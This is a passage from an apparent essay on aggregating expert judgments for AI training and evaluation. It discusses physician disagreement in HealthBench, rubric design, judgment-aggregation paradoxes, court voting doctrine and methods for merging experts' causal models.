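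Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives 3, which under the rubric means that an answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive. The imagined answer has no disclaimer and isn't directive, so a 3 misdescribes it. Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises" that match no expert's judgment.

In training, though, averaging may not produce a compromise at all, because a reward model learns from the differences between answers.

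| Answer | A | B | C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a doctor, no mention of AI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| The same, with an explicit reminder | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 4 |

*Invented scores for boundaries.*

A model trained on the mean would learn to add the reminder, as C wanted, because the other two doctors don't mind either way. Training on the median would teach it nothing about reminders. If B found the reminder cold and took a point off for empathy, the result under the mean would depend on how the two factors were weighted.

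### HealthBench and its 186 physicians

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well chatbots answer medical questions. To check its grading, physicians read a conversation, an answer and one written criterion, then marked whether the answer met the criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, an answer and one of 34 criteria. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of them.

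The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance alone. They actually agreed in 77.5% of cases, which makes kappa roughly 0.38, much less impressive than the raw percentage sounds.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the grades among its sources. The identity of the physician explained 2.4%, and that of the criterion 15.8%. They interpret the other 81.8% as noise, both from physicians reacting differently to particular cases and from physicians grading inconsistently from one occasion to the next.

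This interpretation overstates the noise. The statistical model had terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two answers still counts toward the 81.8%. The disagreement rate can be used to make a rough correction. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree, or 0.22/2 = 0.11, which is about 60% of the total variance of 0.18.

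| Source of variance in the grades | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician's general strictness | 2% |
| Criterion | 16% |
| Other differences between cases, on which physicians agree | 23% |
| Disagreement that general strictness does not explain | 59% |

*The last two rows are estimates from the published disagreement rate.*

The main finding holds after the correction, since general strictness accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the text of the conversation also poorly predicted which cases would divide the physicians.

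### Reducible and irreducible disagreement

One feature that did help to predict disagreement was the kind of uncertainty a question involved, which physicians had recorded separately for part of HealthBench. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing facts or ambiguous wording, so more information could remove it. For example, a user might ask about a dose without giving the patient's age. Irreducible uncertainty remains when the facts are complete but medicine has no settled answer.

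| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Graders disagreed | Odds of disagreement compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

*95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

Real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect, perhaps because doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. When facts are missing, however, each grader has to guess them. As Psychiatrist B said in the other study, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Supplying the missing facts may therefore reduce some of the psychiatrists' disagreement too, including disagreement that looks like a difference in outlook.

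The finding needs some caution because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody supplied the missing facts and had the cases graded again. Graders disagreed most, 30% of the time, on criteria about seeking context. These criteria tend to accompany incomplete questions, so they may account for part of the effect. Completing the questions would also defeat their purpose if they are meant to test whether the chatbot asks for more information.

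*ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers. It finds that the hard cases often involve plausible answers that leave something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A sharper criterion may help by specifying whether an implicit warning is enough.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies' main statistics are both intraclass correlations, but they measure different sources of variance, so they are easy to misread side by side. The psychiatrists' 0.087 is the share of variance that comes from the answers, so a low value means poor agreement. The physicians' 2.4% is the share that comes from the graders, so a low value means the graders are about equally strict.

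The grading scale also affects how much disagreement is visible. Two doctors who give an answer 5 and 3 out of 5 might both mark a criterion as met. A yes-or-no grade reveals a difference in strictness only when the answer falls between the two doctors' thresholds.

The task also affects how much doctors agree. The psychiatrists scored broad qualities such as empathy, while the physicians judged one written criterion at a time. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports that criteria written for a specific case gave more reproducible results than several broad ratings, and that reliability was poor for qualities such as explaining information clearly. Even on the same ratings, the choice of statistic can change the conclusion. In *DischargeBench* (2026), physicians agreed that the conversations were generally good (0.87 by a measure of absolute agreement)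 but disagreed about which were better (a correlation of only 0.21 between their rankings).

The most important difference is that the 2.4% covers only general strictness, averaged over all the criteria, so it can miss disagreements on individual criteria. For example, psychiatrist C's scores were on average only 0.12 points lower than psychiatrist B's across the eight factors, but they were 1.41 points lower on boundaries and about 0.8 higher on both harm factors.

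Borgohain and Mariathas ran a version of the analysis that let each physician be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. This halved the 15.8% of variance attributed to the criterion, which suggests that about 8% of the variance in grades comes from physicians' personal standards for particular criteria. The systematic differences between doctors in HealthBench are therefore more than three times as large as the 2.4% implies, though most of the disagreement still has no known source.

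Three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists differ. If psychiatrists' strictness follows a bell curve, a variance estimated from three of them has a 95% confidence interval running from about 0.3 to 40 times the estimate. The narrow intervals that Jafari and colleagues report reflect their 360 answers, and having the same three psychiatrists grade more answers would not show how strict other psychiatrists are.

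### Whether the disagreement is one of principle

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different but coherent clinical philosophies, which more training or better measurement could not reconcile. Their best evidence is how C treated disclaimers. C applied one standard to almost every answer and could explain it clearly afterwards, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

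But the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so differences in their scores may reflect personal habits or readings of the instructions rather than outlook. No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so we don't know how consistent each one was. Because the interviews came after the scoring, the psychiatrists may have constructed some of their reasons in hindsight.

The rubric probably caused part of the dispute. To earn a 4 for boundaries, an answer needed a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. An answer earned a 2 if it had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that had no disclaimer but did not overstep fit neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the absence of overstepping. C's demand for an explicit statement is closer to the wording for a 4.

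Asking separate questions about the disclaimer and about overstepping would probably have removed much of this disagreement. A and C could then have agreed on what the answer contained. They might still have disagreed about how much a missing reminder should count, which is the weight w in the reward formula, and only that disagreement could be a matter of principle.

The harm scores fit the three outlooks less well. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores to mean that C saw the most danger, but under their rubric a high score means little or no harm. If C followed the rubric, C saw the least danger of the three. If C read the scale backwards, the harm ratings mix two opposite scales and their reliability figures mean little. The supposedly safety-first A also rated the answers as less harmful than B did.

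Clinicians can agree much more closely under other conditions. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians grade 90 simulated conversations, with three grading each one. After training, the clinicians used a form with 30 specific items and reached an alpha of 0.77. The form's rubric classed a failure to tell users that they were talking to an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm, so the clinicians did not have to settle the question that divided A and C.

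This result shows that clinicians can apply a shared standard, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen it. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared its approach to risk. When two of them disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", partly because a single item could move the grade from one extreme to the other.

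A better test of whether the psychiatrists disagree on principle would recruit several with each outlook, ask them to state their outlook before grading, and have them score some answers twice. If outlook affects the grades, psychiatrists who share one should agree with each other more than with the rest. Jafari and colleagues recommend such statements for future work and describe their own result as an existence proof that other panels need to replicate.

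### What the grades are for

Whether 0.77 is a success depends on why the developers wanted the grades. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for graders.

Under the extension model, graders apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle themselves. The designers can test graders against model answers, drop those whose grades diverge from them, and overrule any grade they think is wrong. Bentley and colleagues' procedure suits this role because high agreement shows that the instructions work.

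Under the evidence model, graders help the designers learn either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Under the authority model, graders have a right to decide because they represent the people affected, and the designers accept their decision even when they disagree with it.

| Role of the grades | Who should grade | How to combine the grades |
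|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who can reproduce it | Majority vote, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Majority vote is usually defensible |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the share behind each view |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative sample | A fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

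*A summary of Coyne's recommendations.*

Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting on facts. If three doctors each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With more doctors, the majority is right more often. The benefit shrinks if the doctors share mistaken assumptions, and the theorem does not apply if there is no fact for them to be right about.

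Majority rule needs a different justification when graders are exercising authority. People in the minority may accept losing a vote if they can expect to win others, but a group that always loses has less reason to accept the result. Coyne therefore allows for giving minority groups extra weight. When graders have this role, or when the aim is to learn about a community's views, low agreement is no reason to discard the grades, because a diverse population is likely to disagree.

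Combining roles can make a procedure contradict itself. For example, a company cannot claim that its graders represent the public if it removes those who disagree with it. Coyne warns that a company may also appear to shift responsibility onto its graders while keeping control of the outcome. Some combinations make sense. OpenAI measures its models against its own definitions of desired behaviour (extension) and asks outside clinicians to review those definitions (evidence). These roles are compatible if OpenAI wants its definitions to follow sound clinical judgment and changes them when the clinicians show that they don't.

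The dispute over disclaimers involves several of these roles at once. Any careful reader can check whether an answer contains a reminder that it comes from an AI. Whether such reminders lead people to seek help or to close the chat is also a factual question, but a trial with real users would be far better evidence than a vote among psychiatrists. Whether a chatbot must identify itself even if some users leave as a result is a question of permissibility. Psychiatrists can describe the consequences, but three of them do not represent the public, and a two-to-one majority would give a developer little authority to settle the question. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer support workers may see the matter differently.

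Coyne recommends splitting grading into separate dimensions of this kind and choosing graders and a voting rule for each. The developers would still have to decide what to do when the dimensions conflict, for example when the warmest answer leaves out the reminder. Coyne replies that weighting the dimensions involves the same choice again: the designers could set the weights, experts could advise on them, or a representative group could decide.

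## Voting on reasons and voting on verdicts

A drawback of splitting a judgment into separate questions, as Coyne recommends for chatbot answers, is that a panel's majority answers can contradict its majority verdict. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of three judges hearing a breach of contract claim. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

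| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but by majority vote they find a contract, a breach and no liability. This happens because the majority that finds a contract and the majority that finds a breach have only one judge in common. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) traces earlier versions of it to 1922 and 1952.

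### Three experts and the applicant's college

Suppose a lender lets its model use a feature if and only if the feature is valid and permissible. It asks three experts about the college an applicant attended. Expert 1 thinks college is valid and permissible. Expert 2 agrees that it predicts repayment but considers it unfair. Expert 3 considers it fair but thinks its correlation with repayment is an accident of the lender's past customers.

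| | Valid? | Permissible? | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the premise-based procedure, the panel votes separately on validity and permissibility and derives the verdict from the results, so the model uses college. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each expert works out a verdict privately and the panel votes only on the verdicts, so the model does not use college. The same three opinions therefore set the mask M to 0 or 1, depending on the procedure.

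The conflict can be starker when there are more conditions. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They will give it up only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition has a two-to-one majority even though all three workers oppose funding the device. If the lender added a third condition, such as accurate records, the premise-based procedure could likewise admit a feature that all three experts wanted to exclude.

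If the three kinds of expert in the table are equally common, a larger panel makes the paradox more likely. A random panel of three produces it 22% of the time, and a very large panel almost always does, because two thirds of its members accept each condition but only one third accept both.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They require the group's judgments to be complete (it takes a position on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted). No voting rule can guarantee this for linked questions of this kind while meeting three conditions:

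- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which opinion.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The three experts' votes show why. "College is valid", "college is permissible" and "do not use college" each have two supporters. A rule that treats all experts alike and all questions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting "do not use college" means using it, so a panel that rejects all three uses college while denying that it is valid.

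A panel can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. Giving up universal domain means relying on the experts to disagree less, which is realistic when the dispute is about validity. If new data showed that college predicts repayment for a stable reason, Expert 3 would join Expert 1, and the panel would accept the use of college under both procedures. If the data showed the opposite, all three experts would reject it. A panel should therefore test validity where it can and vote only on the disagreements that remain.

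A group can give up anonymity by letting one person, such as the chair, decide, or give up completeness by answering only the questions on which its members overwhelmingly agree. List and Pettit report that the answers to k questions cannot contradict one another if each needs a majority of more than (k − 1)/k. For the lender's three questions, that is more than two thirds, which means unanimity in a panel of three, so the panel would answer none of them. The developers would still have to choose a default.

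Grandi's results suggest that a panel can also avoid the paradox by weakening the link between the questions. He proves that majority voting gives consistent results whenever the rules connecting the questions can be written as "either/or" statements with at most two parts. "Use a feature only if it is valid" has two parts, because it means "either the feature is unused or it is valid". So does "use a feature only if it is permissible". The paradox comes from the converse rule, that the model must use any feature that is both valid and permissible. This rule has three parts, because it means "the feature is invalid, or impermissible, or in use". A lender that drops it can consistently call college valid and permissible and still leave it out. But no reason for leaving it out would then have the support of a majority of the panel.

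### What each procedure gives up

Both procedures give up systematicity because they treat some questions as more basic than others. The premise-based procedure can overrule most of the experts, and its result depends on which questions count as premises. List shows in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that a panel can reach three different sets of conclusions from the same opinions by choosing different premises. If the lender's panel voted on "permissible?" and "use it?" and derived from those votes whether college is valid, it would conclude that college is invalid, although two of the three experts think it is valid. The lender might then spend money on better data to fix a problem that most of its experts don't think exists.

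The procedure also rewards dishonest voting. Expert 2 wants to exclude college on grounds of fairness but will lose the vote on permissibility. By falsely voting "not valid", Expert 2 creates a majority against validity and gets the exclusion. The false vote also makes the panel's record of its reasons false. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) proves that working out such a manipulation can be computationally very hard in general, but with two questions it is easy. An expert who cares only about the verdict has no such incentive under the conclusion-based procedure.

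Under the conclusion-based procedure, the developers learn that they should remove college, but not whether the panel considers it invalid or impermissible. If college is impermissible because it disadvantages Black applicants, the developers should also look for other variables that carry the same information. If it is only invalid, they may be able to fix the problem with data from a wider range of borrowers.

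Kornhauser and Sager reject any general preference for voting on reasons over voting on verdicts, partly because voting on reasons can discard a voter's doubt about the verdict. Someone who is 70% sure of each of two independent conditions should be only 49% sure that both hold. That person can reasonably vote yes on each condition and no on the verdict, but the premise-based procedure counts only the votes on the conditions. They also point out that people are sometimes surer of a verdict than of any argument for it. An expert may be certain that a lender should not score people by their college, but unsure whether the best objection is about race, class or relevance.

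*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) recommends that courts use a "metavote", in which the judges discuss the case and then vote on which procedure to use. They should consider whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. However, judges who already know one another's opinions can choose the procedure that gives the result they want. Experts 2 and 3, for example, would pick the conclusion-based procedure by two votes to one. A panel of experts can avoid this by choosing its procedure before anyone examines a feature.

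### Which procedure is right more often

If the questions have correct answers, we can compare the two procedures by how often each one reaches the correct answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz make this comparison in *Democracy and Argument* for a university that grants tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. They assume that every voter has the same chance of being right about each condition, that both conditions have the same probability of holding, and that the conditions and the voters' errors are all independent of one another. The table shows what their formulas give for experts who are right about each condition 70% of the time, when each condition holds for half of the features.

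| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| 3 experts: right verdict | 81% | 81% |
| 3 experts: right verdict for the right reasons | 61% | 49% |
| 11 experts: right verdict | 92% | 86% |
| 11 experts: right verdict for the right reasons | 85% | 47% |

A verdict can be right for the wrong reasons. For example, a panel may correctly exclude a feature because it thinks the feature is permissible but invalid, when the feature is actually valid but impermissible. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise-based procedure is always at least as good as the conclusion-based procedure at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. It is also usually better at reaching the right verdict regardless of the reasons, but the conclusion-based procedure can do better when there are few voters, when they are not very competent, or when the conditions rarely hold.

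Adding more experts does little to improve the conclusion-based procedure here. An expert who is right about each condition 70% of the time will recognise that a feature meets both only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Most experts will therefore reject a good feature, and a larger panel makes its rejection more certain. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) shows that the conclusion-based procedure becomes reliable in large groups only if each member's accuracy on a single condition exceeds 0.707, the square root of one half. The premise-based procedure only requires accuracy above 0.5.

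The procedures also differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. With three experts and the same assumptions, the premise-based procedure wrongly admits 17% of the features that meet just one condition, compared with 11% for the conclusion-based procedure. The premise-based procedure wrongly excludes 39% of the features that meet both, compared with 51%. A lender that fears using an unlawful feature more than losing a useful one therefore has some reason to vote on verdicts. That fear has to be strong, though, because the premise-based procedure still did best in a group of 11 when Hartmann and colleagues scored a correct decision as +1, a wrong rejection as 0 and a wrong acceptance as −1.

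Like Condorcet's theorem, these calculations apply only to questions with a correct answer, so they suit questions about validity or what a court would decide better than disputes about fairness.

### Sending each question to different experts

A statistician may be good at judging validity but have no special competence on permissibility. List describes a "distributed" version of the premise-based procedure, in which each specialist votes only on the premise they know about and the group derives its verdict from their answers. This fits Coyne's advice to choose different graders for different questions.

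Specialisation leaves fewer votes on each question, so the specialists have to be noticeably more accurate than everyone else to make up for this. A majority of three specialists who are each right 80% of the time is right 90% of the time, slightly less often than a majority of eleven generalists who are each right 70% of the time, which is right 92% of the time.

List warns that the choice of specialists can also decide the result. If Expert 2 is the lender's lawyer and Expert 3 its statistician, the lawyer finds college impermissible, the statistician finds it invalid, and the lender excludes it on both grounds. If the two experts swap roles but keep the same opinions, each approves college on their assigned question, and the lender uses it.

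### When judges agree on the result for different reasons

American appeal courts normally decide cases by voting on the result, which produced a doctrinal paradox in *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972). Oregon allowed juries to convict by ten votes to two. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices thought the Constitution required unanimous juries in federal trials, and eight thought the states had to follow the same rule as federal courts, whatever it was. But only the four dissenters held both views, so the Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four.

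Lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's reasoning as well as its results, so they need to know which reasoning to follow when none has five votes. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court told them to follow the position of the justices who supported the result on the "narrowest grounds". It applied this rule to a 1966 decision about an allegedly obscene novel. Three justices had ruled for the publisher because the Constitution protected any book with some redeeming social value. Two others thought the government could not ban obscene books at all. The first view was narrower, so it became the law even though only three justices had held it.

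The rule works when one position includes another. Suppose one expert would keep college out of every model and another would keep it out of lending models only. Both support excluding it from lending models, so a developer can safely treat that as the panel's decision. Experts 2 and 3 share no such position, because neither "college is unfair" nor "college is a statistical accident" includes the other, and each expert rejects the other's reason.

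Judges have struggled with cases of this second kind. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), four justices used one test to decide which wetlands federal law protected, and a fifth agreed with the result but used another. Some wetlands could pass one test and fail the other. Some appeals courts applied only the fifth justice's test, while others treated a wetland as protected if it passed either. The confusion lasted until 2023, when five justices agreed on a single test in *Sackett v. EPA*.

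The Supreme Court has often avoided applying *Marks*. In *Nichols v. United States* (1994), it said the test was "more easily stated than applied" and decided the underlying question afresh. It did the same in *Hughes v. United States* (2018), although the parties had asked it to clarify the rule. *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) required unanimous juries in state trials, but the justices could not agree on whether *Apodaca* had ever been a binding precedent. Three members of the majority denied that a view held by only one justice could bind the Court, and the three dissenters thought *Apodaca* should stand. When experts exclude a feature on unrelated grounds, developers would do better to put the disputed question to the panel again, as the Court did in *Nichols*, than to search the old votes for a shared reason.

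### Agreeing on outcomes and leaving the reasons open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sees an advantage in such gaps. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argues that people in a divided society can often agree on a particular result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on a deeper theory. For example, some people support protecting endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, others because they want stable ecosystems or think a rare plant might yield a medicine. They can pass a law without settling whose reason is right. Nobody has to give up a fundamental belief, the losing side loses less, and the law can adapt as opinions change.

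Kornhauser and Sager defend a similar position with an example about abortion. A third of a community would ease restrictions on abortion for the sake of equality, a third would ease them for personal autonomy, and a third would keep them. Neither argument has majority support, but two thirds of the community think the existing law is unjust. Kornhauser and Sager regard that shared judgment as reason enough to change the law.

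Experts can use the same approach for a single decision. Experts 2 and 3 can agree today that the lender should stop using college as a factor. But if the lender next proposes using the applicant's first home address, their agreement does not help them decide, because Expert 2 would ask whom the address disadvantages and Expert 3 would ask how well it predicts.

A model constantly faces new cases, and it can learn only from what the developers record. If the experts agree on answers but give no reasons, the training data may fit several rules equally well. The model will then adopt whichever rule is easiest to learn, as Ross and colleagues' network did with the rule about the corners. When developers use reasons as the training signal, leaving those reasons unsettled lets the training process choose them.

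Sunstein's idea still applies one level down, to the theories behind the experts' objections. The developers need to know that using college is impermissible and what else the objection covers, but the experts don't need to agree on a theory of justice. One expert may object because the law forbids the practice and another because it perpetuates past discrimination. As long as both objections cover the same variables, the model will be the same.

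### The same label for different reasons

Ordinary labelling is a conclusion-based procedure, so annotators can agree on every label in a dataset for different reasons. Researchers have measured this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given another text. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected 1,415 explanations for 122 pairs of texts from the same people who labelled them.

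In one pair, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the statement is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators called the statement false. One pointed out that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other inferred that someone who hates dead plants in winter probably loves summer.

Jiang and colleagues found that annotators chose the same label for very different reasons in 16 of the 122 pairs, or about 13%. This percentage is not an estimate for ordinary text, because they had chosen 110 of the pairs from those on which earlier annotators disagreed. It also depends on what counts as a different reason. They counted explanations as different when the explanations focused on different parts of the text or made different assumptions.

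The follow-up study *Agree, Disagree, Explain* sorted explanations into eight categories, such as reasoning from background knowledge or noting that the text does not mention something. It followed four annotators in this dataset and four in another. Even when all four chose the same label, two annotators' explanations fell into the same category only 62% of the time in the first dataset and 76% in the second. In the first dataset, explanations still matched 54% of the time when the four annotators had used all three labels, so agreement on the label was only weakly linked to agreement on the reason. The link was stronger in the other direction, as annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label.

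A person can also keep a label and change the reason for it. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) asked people to judge statements against a written caption and later against the photograph it described. They examined 850 pairs of explanations, all for statements on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between caption and photograph. In 234 pairs the annotator kept both the label and the reason, and in 157 the label stayed the same but the reason changed. Some change is natural, since a photograph contains evidence that a caption leaves out. But anyone who compared only the labels would have missed the 157 changed reasons.

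Collecting annotators' reasons does not solve the problem if developers then combine them by majority vote. Suppose three annotators label a post as hate speech, but each highlights a different word. No word has a majority, so the combined mask marks every word as irrelevant. If the developers penalise the model for relying on irrelevant words, they train it to give the annotators' answer while discouraging it from using any of their reasons. Averaging the masks would only weaken the penalty. Keeping every highlighted word, the option Kamp and colleagues' results favour, would leave all three reasons available.

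## Combining experts' causal models

An expert who votes on whether education is a valid reason for a credit decision usually has a view about what causes people to repay, but the vote records only a yes or no. A lender can instead ask each expert what they think causes repayment, and researchers have developed ways to combine the answers.

### Variables, arrows and equations

A causal model consists of variables, arrows and equations. The variables are things that can differ between people, such as education, family wealth and repayment. An arrow from education to repayment means that changing someone's education would change their chance of repaying, even if everything else stayed the same. Each variable with arrows pointing into it has an equation that calculates its value from the variables those arrows come from.

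Suppose a lender's records show that 93% of graduates repay their loans, compared with 87% of other borrowers. One expert thinks education raises the ability to repay, and draws an arrow from education to repayment. The equation is

chance of repaying = 87% + 6 points for a degree

Another expert thinks family wealth explains both, and draws arrows from wealth to education and from wealth to repayment, but none from education to repayment. This expert's equation is

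chance of repaying = 85% + 10 points for a wealthy family

If 80% of graduates and 20% of other borrowers come from wealthy families, the wealth expert's equation also gives 93% for graduates (85 + 0.8 × 10) and 87% for other borrowers (85 + 0.2 × 10). The lender's records do not include family wealth, so they fit both models equally well.

The models give different predictions for what would happen if education alone changed. We compute these predictions with an intervention, which means setting education to a chosen value, ignoring whatever normally determines it, and leaving the other equations unchanged. The education expert predicts that if borrowers without degrees received them, their repayment rate would rise from 87% to 93%. The wealth expert predicts that it would stay at 87%, because a degree does not change their parents' wealth.

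A lender that only wants to predict repayment can use education under either model, as long as the link between education and wealth holds. But if new scholarships reduced the share of graduates from wealthy families to 50%, the wealth expert would expect graduates' repayment rate to fall to 90%, while the education expert would expect no change.

### Why a panel cannot simply vote on the arrows

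One shortcut is to ignore the arrows in the experts' causal models and average their probabilities. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) shows that this can create links that none of the experts believe in. Suppose two experts agree that illness and job loss are independent among borrowers. One gives each event a probability of 10%, and the other gives each 30%. Their probabilities for both happening to the same borrower are 1% and 9%, which average 5%. But the averaged probability of each event is 20%, and two independent events with that probability would both occur only 4% of the time. The averaged model therefore links illness to job loss, a link both experts reject.

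Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the arrows in the causal graph before the probabilities. However, a majority vote on each arrow can produce a loop, in which a variable is among its own causes.

| | Education → income | Income → savings | Savings → education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

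None of the three experts believes in a loop, but the majority's diagram has one. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, no rule for combining diagrams can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any combination of loop-free diagrams.
- **Acyclicity:** the group's diagram never contains a loop.
- **Unbiasedness:** whether the group draws an arrow depends only on the experts' opinions about that arrow, and the rule does not favour drawing it over leaving it out.
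- **Non-dictatorship:** no single expert's diagram always becomes the group's.

The theorem is related to List and Pettit's result about voting on reasons, and some of the ways around it are similar. A panel can again require a large majority, but this may leave the diagram with almost no arrows. It can vote on the arrows in a fixed order and reject any that would complete a loop, but then whoever sets the order can influence the result. It can also choose the loop-free diagram that differs least from the experts' diagrams in total. In the example, this produces a three-way tie between the experts' own diagrams.

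The most useful way for a lender to avoid a loop is to have the experts agree on the order in which things happen. If causes must come before their effects, no voting threshold can produce a loop. The loop in the table arises because "savings" covers both the money people have before college and the money they put aside from later earnings. With separate variables for the two, the majority's diagram runs from early savings to education, then to income, and then to later savings.

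Voting on each arrow separately can also miss a point everyone agrees on, just as a majority vote can discard every word that annotators highlighted. If three experts all think education improves repayment, but one thinks it works through income, another through financial knowledge and the third through steadier work, the majority's diagram shows no effect of education on repayment. Bradley and colleagues raise this problem but don't propose a solution.

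### Merging models that fit together

*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) merges experts' models instead of voting on them, but only if the models are compatible. Suppose a third expert thinks education raises income, and income raises repayment. This model doesn't contradict the education expert's, because it only adds income as a step between education and repayment.

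Two models are fully compatible if, for every variable they share, one of them gives the same causal account as the other in at least as much detail. For the income expert's account of repayment to replace the education expert's, it has to meet three conditions:

1. The education expert's direct causes of repayment (here, just education) are the nearest causes of repayment in the income expert's model that both models include.
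2. Outside factors in the income expert's model affect repayment only through those causes.
3. If both models fix their shared variables at the same values, they give the same repayment rate.

The models would fail the third condition if the income expert thought a degree added 4 points instead of 6. They would fail the second if local unemployment also affected income. Alrajeh and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the experts hold such outside factors at a default value, such as average unemployment.

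The merged model takes the equation for each variable from whichever model describes it in more detail. Here the result is the income expert's model. In other cases, each expert knows more about a different variable, and the merged model can predict the effect of changing two things that neither expert had considered together. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model preserves each expert's conclusions about their own variables, given the default values. The wealth expert's model cannot be merged with the other two, because changing education affects repayment in those models but not in this one.

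Alrajeh and colleagues say their method meets every condition of the impossibility theorem except neutrality, the part of unbiasedness that forbids favouring one answer about an arrow. But the method produces no merged model when experts are incompatible, so in practice it also gives up universal domain.

They also define partial compatibility, which applies to models that list different causes of the same thing without contradicting each other. In their example, two experts on radicalisation in American prisons both think it depends partly on order in the prison. The expert on a Pennsylvania prison attributes disorder to corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom of movement, while the expert on Texas prisons attributes it to rapid growth in prisoner numbers, the use of inmates to keep order, and deprivation. The merged model includes all six causes but leaves some combinations of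 them undefined.

A lender could face the same problem if one expert had studied how income affects repayment among people without medical debts, and another had studied medical debts among people with average incomes. The merged model would include both causes but make no prediction about people with low incomes and large medical debts, because neither expert had studied them.

When models conflict in one place, Alrajeh and colleagues suggest splitting them into parts and merging the parts that agree. In their analysis of a child's death from abuse in Britain, the parts cover the family, social services, the police and the courts, roughly matching the experts' specialities. A policymaker can then act on an agreed part while the experts still dispute another.

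### Weighting the candidates

For models that cannot be merged, Alrajeh and colleagues calculate how likely each candidate is to be right. The policymaker first gives each expert a probability of being right. For every compatible set of experts, the method multiplies the probabilities that those experts are right by the probabilities that the others are wrong. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1.

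Suppose the lender gives the education expert a probability of 0.5, the wealth expert 0.6 and the income expert 0.4.

| Who is right | Education × wealth × income | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Education expert only | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 26.1% |
| Wealth expert only | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 39.1% |
| Income expert only | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 17.4% |
| Education and income experts | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 17.4% |

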